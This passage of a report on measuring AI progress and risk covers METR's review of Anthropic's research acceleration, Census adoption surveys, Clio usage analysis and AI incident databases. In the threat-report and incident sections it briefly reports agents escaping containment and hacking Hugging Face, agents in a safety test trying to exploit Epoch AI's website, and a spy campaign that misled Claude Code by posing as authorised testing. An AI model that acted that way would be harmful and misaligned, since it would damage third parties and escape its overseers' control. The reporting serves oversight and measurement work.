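The interviews help explain how AI could have such an effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but that with AI they now try many more ideas. Staff said AI mainly assisted people and did little research entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this was beginning to change. Another interviewee thought hiring was probably the largest cause of the speed-up.

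Anthropic's employees gave a far higher number in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, about double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two of METR's reasons: employees put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

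A simple model shows how far the two can differ. Suppose the pace of research depends on effective labour L and computing power for experiments K, both measured relative to an earlier date:

pace = L^w × K^(1 − w),

where w is the weight of labour. If labour and compute count equally and compute stays the same, twelve times the labour makes research only about 3.5 times as fast. With a weight of 0.3 for labour, it makes research about 2.1 times as fast. The 12× polls and METR's twofold estimate could therefore both be true, but the polls would fit many other estimates just as well.

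People are also poor judges of the gain itself. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent thought AI tools had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt even those numbers. In the spring, Anthropic had reported that Mythos made its employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI helps the company as much as enabling every technical employee to do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay considers a gain that large very unlikely.

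Records of work don't rely on self-assessment, but they still need interpretation. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), the METR researcher who led the original time-horizon study, infers from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and notes that colleagues at METR disagree with him.

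The inference is sensitive to that assumption. If coding has a one-third weight in a researcher's output and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code doubles the output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. If half of the new code is padding, output rises only to about 1.6 times its original level. Even a correct figure would describe only researchers' output, and its effect on the pace of progress again depends on how much experiments need compute.

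### Other explanations for the bend

Most of the evidence for the 80% is private, so critics have mainly examined the curve. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may simply have caught up with OpenAI. When the ECI of the best models began to rise faster in 2024, nearly all the acceleration came from OpenAI, which had introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's ECI did not begin to rise faster until late 2025, when its growth rate increased by about the same factor.

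On this account, each company roughly doubled its pace once, when it adopted the new kind of training. Nobody credited OpenAI's earlier acceleration to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak to help much. It would be odd to explain such a similar acceleration at Anthropic in an entirely different way.

This is a strong argument about the start of the acceleration, and it is consistent with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It is less convincing for October 2026, because AI was by then doing much more of the work at Anthropic, and a change in training methods a year earlier does not rule out a growing contribution from AI since. If the acceleration came from a one-time catch-up, Anthropic's rate of progress should now stay level or fall back, whereas it should keep rising if better models are speeding up the research. METR saw evidence that some growth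 rates had recently increased further, which favours the explanation that better models are speeding up research, but readers cannot see how strong that evidence is.

Another possible explanation is model size. Mythos belongs to a family of larger models than Opus, Anthropic's earlier flagship line, and dprkay suspects that the change of family caused a jump. In a redrawn version of METR's chart, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well. METR's evidence from newer models counts against a jump with no change of slope, but it does not rule out a jump combined with a steeper slope. The distinction matters for forecasts because a jump adds points only once, while a steeper slope adds more every year.

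METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would also make the recent acceleration look larger than it is. If the normal rate was 20 points a year instead of 15, a recent rate of 29 would be an acceleration by a factor of about 1.45. Anthropic would still be advancing at 29 points a year, so this objection weakens the claim that progress has sped up more than the claim that the current pace is dangerous.

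Part of the change could also come from Anthropic hiring more researchers or giving them more computing power for experiments. METR's published statement rules out faster growth in training compute, but experiment compute is separate. An outsider would need figures for headcount and experiment compute over time to tell a larger research effort from a more productive one. METR could see headcount, but a public estimate of how much each input contributed would reveal a good deal about how Anthropic works.

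AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, so it could overstate progress on other work. But METR also saw evidence that growth in AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more capable models, also refers to "dramatic acceleration". In practice, the debate has been about whether the pace of research has doubled.

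In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the staff survey cited in the report had too few respondents and overly coarse questions. It also thought the argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report again rated the risk from automated research as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report, found Anthropic noticeably less confident in this rating than before, because models had saturated its best task-based tests. When a company can no longer use such tests to show that its models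 fall short, it has to rely on estimates of overall progress.

| When | Where | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Public Risk Report | AI speeds up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August 2026 | Private version of the report | Just below 2, but more than 2 "seems plausible" |
| September 2026 | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5; no sustained twofold acceleration |
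| Before METR's report | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| November 2026 | METR's assessment | 1.9 on AECI; about 2 overall |

A system card is the document on testing and safety that a developer publishes with a model. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models. The numbers in the table don't all measure the same thing, because the August statements are about AI's effect on research, while the index measures improvement from any cause.

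In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and judged it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version of the report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

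The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number. If we treat METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true acceleration is above 2. "Below 2" is therefore an honest best estimate, but anyone who wants an early warning should act well before the probability reaches 50%, because waiting for proof uses up the time the warning was meant to provide.

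The word "sustained" in the September finding raises the same difficulty. If progress on AECI rose from 15 to 29 points a year, the models would be only about 2.3 points ahead of the old trend after two months. By dprkay's reading of METR's chart, two versions of what appears to be the same model can differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points. After six months the lead would be seven points, which is much easier to distinguish from noise. A company that waits for a sustained change will therefore recognise it months after it began.

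Publication took longer still, with just over 16 weeks passing between 15 July and METR's review. At twice the old pace, that equals more than seven months of ordinary progress. Anthropic finished training Models 3 and 4 during those weeks. After METR published its assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in a comment, which Zvi quotes, that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

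### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted information.

Outsiders can check some of the trend. They can redraw METR's chart, and nostalgebraist notes that the late-2025 bend also appears in the ordinary ECI for Anthropic's public models. Outsiders have much less information about AI's share of the acceleration. The redactions also cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or of compute for experiments. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the assessment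 and it is not confident in the result.

The public therefore has a conclusion about the coming year but little of the reasoning behind it. METR acknowledges that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain about how to combine the evidence. According to the German text reproduced in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal for questions this important.

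Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". If Anthropic has found methods that double the pace of research, publishing them could spread the acceleration that worries METR.

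This is a good reason to withhold methods from competitors, but a weaker reason to withhold the evidence from a government, which can receive commercial secrets in confidence. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the material. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against the Responsible Scaling Policy. That analysis would add useful detail, but it would not replace an independent check of the redacted evidence.

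### Indicators that companies could report regularly

An eleven-week investigation is too slow and expensive to repeat every month. Anthropic has begun to publish a more regular measure, its R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so part of the rise could come from a change in how they rate the work.

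If the 26% took no time and everything else went on as before, research would be 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. Doubling the speed would require a share of 50%. But the index leaves out work in which a person leads and Claude assists, and METR's interviews suggest that most of the gain came from this work. Research could therefore speed up considerably while the index was still low, so the index would signal acceleration late and independent work by AI earlier.

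The index is also hard to extrapolate because two observations are consistent with very different growth paths. The share would reach 51% in February 2027 if it kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, but about 92% if it followed an S-shaped curve through the same two values, taking the first as 1%.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's success rates on real research tasks. The two companies' figures also measure different things, so nobody can use them for a comparison. OpenAI has called for mandatory reporting of indicators of research acceleration. A legal requirement could impose common definitions and stop companies from dropping a measure when its results become embarrassing, though companies would still have a reason to count in ways that favour them.

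OpenAI's proposal to publish progress in pre-training would add a measure that needs no staff surveys and no judgement about who led a project. It uses perplexity, the measure of prediction error that OpenAI released for its base models in December. If p is the probability that a model gives to each token that actually comes next, then

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p).

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it 50% has a perplexity of 2. To compare their models' perplexities, companies would have to use the same text, which none of the models had been trained on, and adjust for the different ways the models divide it into tokens. Even then, perplexity would measure only what a model learns before reinforcement learning. If nostalgebraist is right about what changed Anthropic's trend in 2025, a chart of pre-training progress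 might not have shown it.

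## Deployment: surveys and companies' usage records

Perplexity and benchmark scores describe a model before deployment. How much harm it does afterward depends on who uses it, for what, and how carefully they check the results. Suppose a clinic has an agent update 1,000 patient records a day. The agent gets 2% of them wrong and staff catch 90% of the mistakes, so they miss two wrong records a day. A year later the clinic buys a better model that gets only 1% wrong. The clinic now gives it 10,000 records a day, and staff who have come to trust the agent catch only half of its mistakes. They miss 50 wrong records a day, 25 times as many as before, even though the error rate has halved.

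Evidence about how people use AI comes from surveys and from AI companies' records of customer usage. A survey can cover every supplier's products, including open-weight models, but the answers are brief and often come from someone who doesn't know what colleagues do. A company can see the work people do with AI, but only when they use its own models.

### A survey question that changed twice

The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 firms every two weeks. It rotates through 1.2 million firms, so each one receives the survey once every twelve weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks. By late 2025 the figure was about 10%.

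The Bureau had asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out uses such as marketing. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, reports that among European firms that use AI, only 21% use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions", and reported adoption jumped to 17% because firms were now reporting uses that the old question excluded.

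*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts AI use in healthcare at 17.3% for early November 2025 and 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026. The apparent growth rate depends on which of the table's figures an analyst compares.

| Figures used | Start | End | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow question only | 3.7%, September 2023 | 10%, October 2025 | 17 months |
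| Narrow question, then broad | 10%, October 2025 | 24.6%, October 2026 | 9 months |
| Broad question only | 17.3%, November 2025 | 24.6%, October 2026 | 21 months |

Joining the two series would make it look as if adoption had started doubling almost twice as fast. Data collected with consistent wording show no sign of such a change. Rescaling the old figures is also unreliable, because nobody knows how the ratio between the two measures changed over time. The St. Louis Fed applied the European ratio to the American figure of about 7% for early 2025 and got 34%, but the figure from the broader question later turned out to be half that.

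The wording changed again in October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The software developer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reproduces all three versions of the question. The newest explains that the technology was formerly called AI, but also changes the list of examples. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first survey with the new wording, while "yes" answers fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. Adoption may therefore have fallen or risen slightly, depending on how many of the "do not know" firms use AI, and the Bureau has not explained the change.

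Short dips can mislead as well. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which AI use by the largest firms seemed to fall from about 14% to 12%. Willison's update, which uses the broader question, shows AI use in the same group rising from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

Firms' plans have been a good guide to AI adoption six months ahead. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and about 9% were using it at the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) reports that firms surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 expected adoption to reach 22% within six months. Surveys from mid-May to mid-July put it between 20.6% and 21.7%. Six months' notice gives a regulator enough time to issue guidance to an industry that is about to start using AI.

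### What counts as a user

Bonney and colleagues estimated that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when they weighted each firm by its number of employees. The weighted figure is higher because large firms use AI more. The 18% figure suits an agency that has to advise every business, while the 32% figure is closer to the share of workers whose employer uses AI somewhere, though many of those workers may never use it themselves.

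Other surveys give much higher numbers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of people who had completed the bank's own training programme for small businesses. These owners are probably keener than most to try new tools, so the 86% figure is weak evidence about small businesses in general.

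A "yes" is also little help in judging risk. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firm. In the Goldman Sachs survey, only 15% of businesses had fully built AI into their core operations. A clinic that uses AI to write advertisements and one that uses it to read scans would both answer "yes" to the Census Bureau.

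### How Clio summarises private conversations

Companies can see such differences in their customers' conversations, but there are too many to read, and people share private matters in them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's solution, a system in which AI models read the conversations and analysts see only the patterns. If someone asks for help with a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, Clio handles the conversation like this:

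1. A model writes a short summary without private details, such as "help drafting a complaint to a landlord". Clio also records attributes such as the language and the number of turns.
2. Another model converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. Clio then groups neighbouring summaries.
3. A model reads a sample from each group and gives the group a title and a description, again leaving out private information.
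4. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or contain too few conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum.
5. A model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that still reveal something private. Clio arranges the rest in a hierarchy, from broad subjects down to narrow tasks.

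The grouping method is k-means. An analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and the program looks for k centres that make

Σ ‖xᵢ − mᵢ‖²

as small as it can, where xᵢ is the list of numbers for summary i and mᵢ is the centre nearest to it. The program assigns every summary to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until little changes.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final descriptions. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company could afford to do it daily.

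An accuracy of 94% is good enough to measure common uses of AI but not rare ones. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 concerns some dangerous topic and that Clio spreads its errors evenly over 20 categories. In a million conversations, the dangerous category would receive about 940 that belong there and more than 3,100 that don't. Real errors are unlikely to be so evenly spread, but an analyst would still have to check the category before relying on its size.

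The privacy rules also hide small groups, where the worst misuse may be. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. In one investigation, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. In another, a network of accounts had used the same complicated prompt to produce sexual role-play.

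### What people use Claude and ChatGPT for

Anthropic uses the same approach for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The latest edition available in mid-November, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), classifies what each conversation produces. The most common outputs are explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

The most useful measure for risk in Anthropic's usage records is autonomy, meaning how much Claude decides for itself, which a model rates from 1 to 5. Autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a product for agents, than in Anthropic's chat and office products. About two thirds of that difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of work. The median chat user went back and forth with Claude 13 times to produce a blog post, while the median Claude Code user wrote one prompt. The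 difference shrank but did not disappear when Anthropic compared only sessions that ran on its Sonnet models. People who choose Claude Code may prefer to delegate, but either way, testing the model alone would not reveal how little they supervise it.

The Index's method has also changed between editions. Earlier editions used seven-day samples, whereas the June edition draws on conversations from every day. In the June data, tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A one-week sample in mid-April could have made this seasonal peak look like a trend.

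OpenAI's counterpart, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), covers many more people. Automated classifiers sorted messages from about 1.1 million conversations, so that no person had to read them. By July 2025, ChatGPT had around 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week. The share of messages unrelated to work had risen from 53% to 73% in a year. Only 4.2% of messages concerned programming. On Claude.ai in 2024, web and mobile app development alone accounted for more than 10% of conversations, so neither company's records represent AI use as a whole.

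Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. Out of 18 billion messages a week, that is about 340 million, enough for even a low rate of bad advice to affect many people. The study is less informative about deliberate misuse because it covers consumer accounts and leaves out those that OpenAI had banned.

### How long agents work without a person stepping in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise AI agents. A turn is the time Claude Code works before it stops or someone interrupts it. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest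 tasks doubled.

The longest turns grew from 25 to 45 minutes in three months. That is a doubling every three and a half months, almost the same as METR's latest pace for time horizons. Unlike METR's figure, Anthropic's is the model's own running time, which falls if the model gets faster, so the match may be a coincidence. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that people were learning to trust abilities the models already had, and that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

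If that is right, unsupervised use could keep growing for some time even if capabilities stopped improving. Whether that is dangerous depends on the work. An agent with access to a bank's live systems can do much more damage in less than a minute than one working on a copy of some code can do in 45 minutes. Experienced users approve actions automatically more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often, so fewer manual approvals don't necessarily mean that nobody is watching.

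### The November 2025 espionage report

Companies also search their records for criminals, spies and propagandists, and publish some of the cases in threat reports. An investigation usually starts when an automated classifier flags a conversation or someone outside the company sends a tip. Analysts then look for related accounts, work out what the users were trying to do, ban them, and warn victims and the authorities where necessary. Because companies choose which cases to disclose, the reports aren't a random sample of misuse.

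In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic described an operation that it had detected that September and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few of them. It hid its purpose by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to be doing authorised security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Claude made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work.

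Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too few technical details for them to check its account. The 80–90% figure is particularly hard to interpret, because choosing a target may take a person five minutes and matter more than hours of automated scanning.

The case nevertheless gave a clearer early warning than capability tests had. The models that struggled with AISI's multi-stage attacks that year had to work alone, whereas the spies chose Claude's targets and made the important decisions themselves. Anthropic notified affected organisations early, but others had to wait for the public report, which came two months after the operation was detected.

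### Why detected misuse is hard to count

A rise in detected cases can mean more misuse or better detection. If N is the number of abusive accounts and p the share that the company finds, the number of detected cases is

D = N × p.

Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in one group of unrestricted role-play and 60% in a group about writing extremely violent and sexual fiction. If Anthropic improved the classifiers so that they flagged 62% of the first group, the number of flagged conversations in that group would double without any change in users' behaviour. The classifiers also flagged harmless material, including job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, so fixing these errors could make misuse seem to fall.

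To separate the two causes, a company would have to estimate how many cases it misses. Ecologists do this with animals they can't count directly. If a classifier finds 200 abusive accounts, a separate search finds 150, and 60 are on both lists, the classifier has found 40% of the accounts in the second search. If it also found 40% of all abusive accounts, the total would be 500. This works only if the two searches are independent. If both tend to miss the same careful users, the true total is higher. Even so, publishing such an estimate with each threat report would make a trend in detected cases much easier to interpret.

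No estimate of this kind covers misuse outside the company's systems. Someone can divide a project among several companies' models so that each company sees only a harmless part. A banned user can switch to an open-weight model, a few months behind the best closed ones, and run it on a private computer that no company monitors. The first company's figures would then show less misuse even though the user had only switched models. Anthropic's coverage of its own systems is also incomplete. It left business customers out of the published Clio analysis, and it cannot analyse some accounts because their contracts forbid it to keep their data.

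### Harms that leave no pattern in the records

Usage records are best at revealing harms that produce many similar conversations, such as the spam network, but they can also correct expectations. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Clio to look for risks it had not anticipated, including disinformation campaigns. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning that broke its rules, such as writing campaign material. This is somewhat reassuring about Claude, but propagandists could have used other models, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent.

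A single person seeking help with a biological weapon leaves no such pattern. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding one extreme case, so a company has to rely on classifiers that examine each conversation, despite the gaps described above. Usage records also don't cover what happens after a conversation. They may show that someone asked for medical advice, but not whether that person followed it and became ill.

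Slow changes in people are even harder to detect. In the survey linked to the June Economic Index, 68% of respondents said they were learning more with AI, and those who delegated most reported learning as much as everyone else. Anthropic cautions that skills can erode even while people feel they are learning. The respondents were also unusual, since about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. To find out whether skills are declining, researchers would have to repeatedly test the same people without AI over several years.

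## Harm: AI incident databases

Usage records end with the conversation, so evidence of any later harm has to come from other sources. Two public databases record incidents from around the world, meaning events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which relies on public submissions and human editors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM), which relies on software that scans the news.

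### Editors and software

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database. Most reports are news articles, but court filings and companies' own disclosures are also accepted. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how editors process them. An editor checks that the report describes a specific event and considers whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If the database already covers the event, the editor adds the report to the existing record, which also includes later lawsuits, fines and apologies. Otherwise the editor opens a new record with a number, a date and a description of about 500 characters. Editors don't rule on whether allegations are true, so many titles include "allegedly" or "reportedly".

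Near misses also count, but only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A case qualifies if a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice, but usually not if a robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

AIM starts from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents and hazards. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't yet. The models then classify each article separately, and the group takes the most common label. Another model uses three of the articles to write a title, a summary and most of the details.

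To catch duplicates, the software turns each summary into a list of numbers, much as Clio does with conversations. It compares a new summary a with each older summary b by calculating

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is close to 1 when the two summaries mean nearly the same thing. A language model looks at the ten most similar events and decides whether the new one belongs with any of them. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

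### One scam in two records

Both collections include a romance scam case in which prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people on 2 September 2026. The group allegedly used voice-changing software to pose as women on dating apps and defraud more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million).

| | AI Incident Database | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Entry appeared under | Mid-November 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
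| Wording | The ring "allegedly" used the software | States the fraud as fact |
| The suspects | 57 indicted, in the attached news article | 57 arrested |
| Who wrote the entry | A human editor | A language model |

AIM was ten weeks faster, which matters to a bank that wants to warn its customers. The database's account was more precise about what prosecutors had and hadn't proved.

The scam began in 2022, so its place on a chart depends on which date the analyst uses. AIM dates it to September 2026. The database added it in November 2026, but under its rules the preferred date is when the harm first occurred, which could be four years earlier. Both collections count the scam as one incident, although it had more than 20,000 victims. The database gives the same weight to an attempt to cheat a Florida couple with a fake picture of their missing puppy.

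### The latest totals

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a collection of more than 750 incidents. By 15 November 2026, the highest incident number in the database was 1828, though the true total may be slightly lower because editors sometimes merge records. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October.

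Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, publishes quarterly posts that show how many numbers it has added since. The table combines the figures from Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for May to July with those from the three roundups before it. Atherton posted the earliest of these in November 2025.

| Period | New incident numbers |
|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 |
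| February–April 2026 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 |

Up to 210 more followed between the start of August and mid-November, a pace of about 180 a quarter.

AIM is much larger, with about 19,011 incidents and hazards on 12 November 2026. Its growth rate is unclear because the OECD showed inconsistent totals in mid-September, about 17,629 when the newest entry was from 14 September but only about 17,048 when the newest was from 16 September. AIM has since added either 23 or 34 entries a day, depending on which total is used. The totals may differ because the OECD changed its method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older events. The OECD's own description of AIM also gives two averages, around 10 a day and 30 a day.

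### Why the count can rise without the risk

Much of the jump to 148 new records in the summer of 2026 reflects what the editor chose to read. Atherton noticed faked videos around Kosovo's election and searched the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 records concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Without those 15, the quarterly count would have risen by 22% instead of 36%. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

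Many of the new records also describe older events. Of the first 122 in that batch, 119 have a date, and only 41 of those dates fall between May and July 2026. An analyst tracking trends in harm should therefore sort incidents by when they happened and expect counts for recent months to be too low until editors catch up.

AIM has more trouble with duplicates. It collects articles on an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that the software is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. AIM can therefore count a story several times if it stays in the news. In July 2026, for example, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AIM covered the attack that month in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), and again in September in an entry that also covered an unrelated copyright lawsuit.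 The AI Incident Database lists its 12 reports on the attack under a single incident number. On 12 November, AIM also had two entries about smart glasses and cheating in South Korean exams.

Incident counts also depend on how a database defines an incident. By 2022 the AI Incident Database had a backlog of submissions about risks that had not yet harmed anyone. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that the editors put these in a separate category, called issues. If they had widened the definition of an incident instead, the count would have jumped without any increase in harm. AIM combines incidents and hazards in its headline total. Of 17 entries it dated 12 November, eight were hazards, including a funding round for a drone software company and a speech about jobs by a governor of the US Federal Reserve.

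Even a perfect count of incidents would rise if people used AI more. Suppose people use AI systems a billion times in one year and 100 incidents occur, then use them three billion times the next year and 200 occur. The number of incidents has doubled, but the rate has fallen by a third, from 0.1 to 0.067 per million uses. The count matters more to a fraud office, which has twice as many cases to investigate, while the rate matters more to a customer deciding whether to use the product, because the risk of each use is lower.

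In practice nobody knows what share of incidents reaches the record. If U is the number of uses, r the chance that a use leads to an incident and s the share of incidents that someone records, then

recorded incidents = U × r × s.

In the example, r × s fell by a third. If press attention doubled s over the same year, the risk per use, r, fell by two thirds. If journalists lost interest and s halved, r rose by a third. The doubling in recorded incidents is therefore consistent with AI becoming either much safer or more dangerous.

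The OECD tries to account for media attention by comparing its incident count with the total amount of AI news. At a conference in January, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but that their share of AI-related news events was stable. It now states on AIM's website that the share has gone down. The comparison is a useful check on the impression that AI news is all bad, but both numbers depend on what journalists choose to cover. If newspapers printed twice as many stories about AI products and twice as many about AI accidents, the share would stay the same even if the risk had changed. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) rightly avoids treating coverage as a measure of harm. It sorts the reports into 14 themes and describes which ones receive a growing or shrinking share of coverage.

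### Harms that never enter the record

An incident has to become public before either collection can include it. Job applicants rejected by software rarely learn why, and employers have little reason to announce that their screening tools were unfair. The AI Incident Database includes an allegation that Eightfold AI's hiring tools secretly scored applicants, but only because the allegation became public. Even serious harm to individuals can take years to appear. Police in Maryland allegedly arrested Kimberlee Williams in 2021 because of a mistaken face recognition match, and the case entered the database in 2026.

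Harm spread thinly over many people is easy to miss too. Another record from 2026 covers an allegation that pricing software had helped Californian petrol stations coordinate higher prices since 2022. A driver who pays slightly too much has no way of noticing. The two collections treat studies of such patterns differently. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file a study as an issue, which isn't counted as an incident, if it finds a pattern of harm but identifies no specific events. AIM counts some of these studies as incidents. On 12 November, it counted research by the charity ActionAid, which found that Instagram's algorithm suggested misogynistic posts to men in Italy who had searched for football.

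AI's role in a visible harm is sometimes unclear. Someone who receives a scam message can seldom tell whether a person or a model wrote it. In October 2026, agents in another company's safety test tried to exploit Epoch AI's website. Epoch AI published an account but did not name the models, because it had been unable to verify which ones were involved. The event is in the database, but nobody can use it to compare developers.

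Atherton and McGregor expect the records to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language news, and to underrepresent harms to marginalised groups or inside private organisations. They caution that a country with no records may still have incidents. A low count could result from either safe systems or a weak press.

### Duties to report

News coverage misses these cases partly because the people who know about them don't have to tell anyone. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) offers governments 29 common criteria for describing an incident, so that reports from different countries can be compared. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to report incidents.

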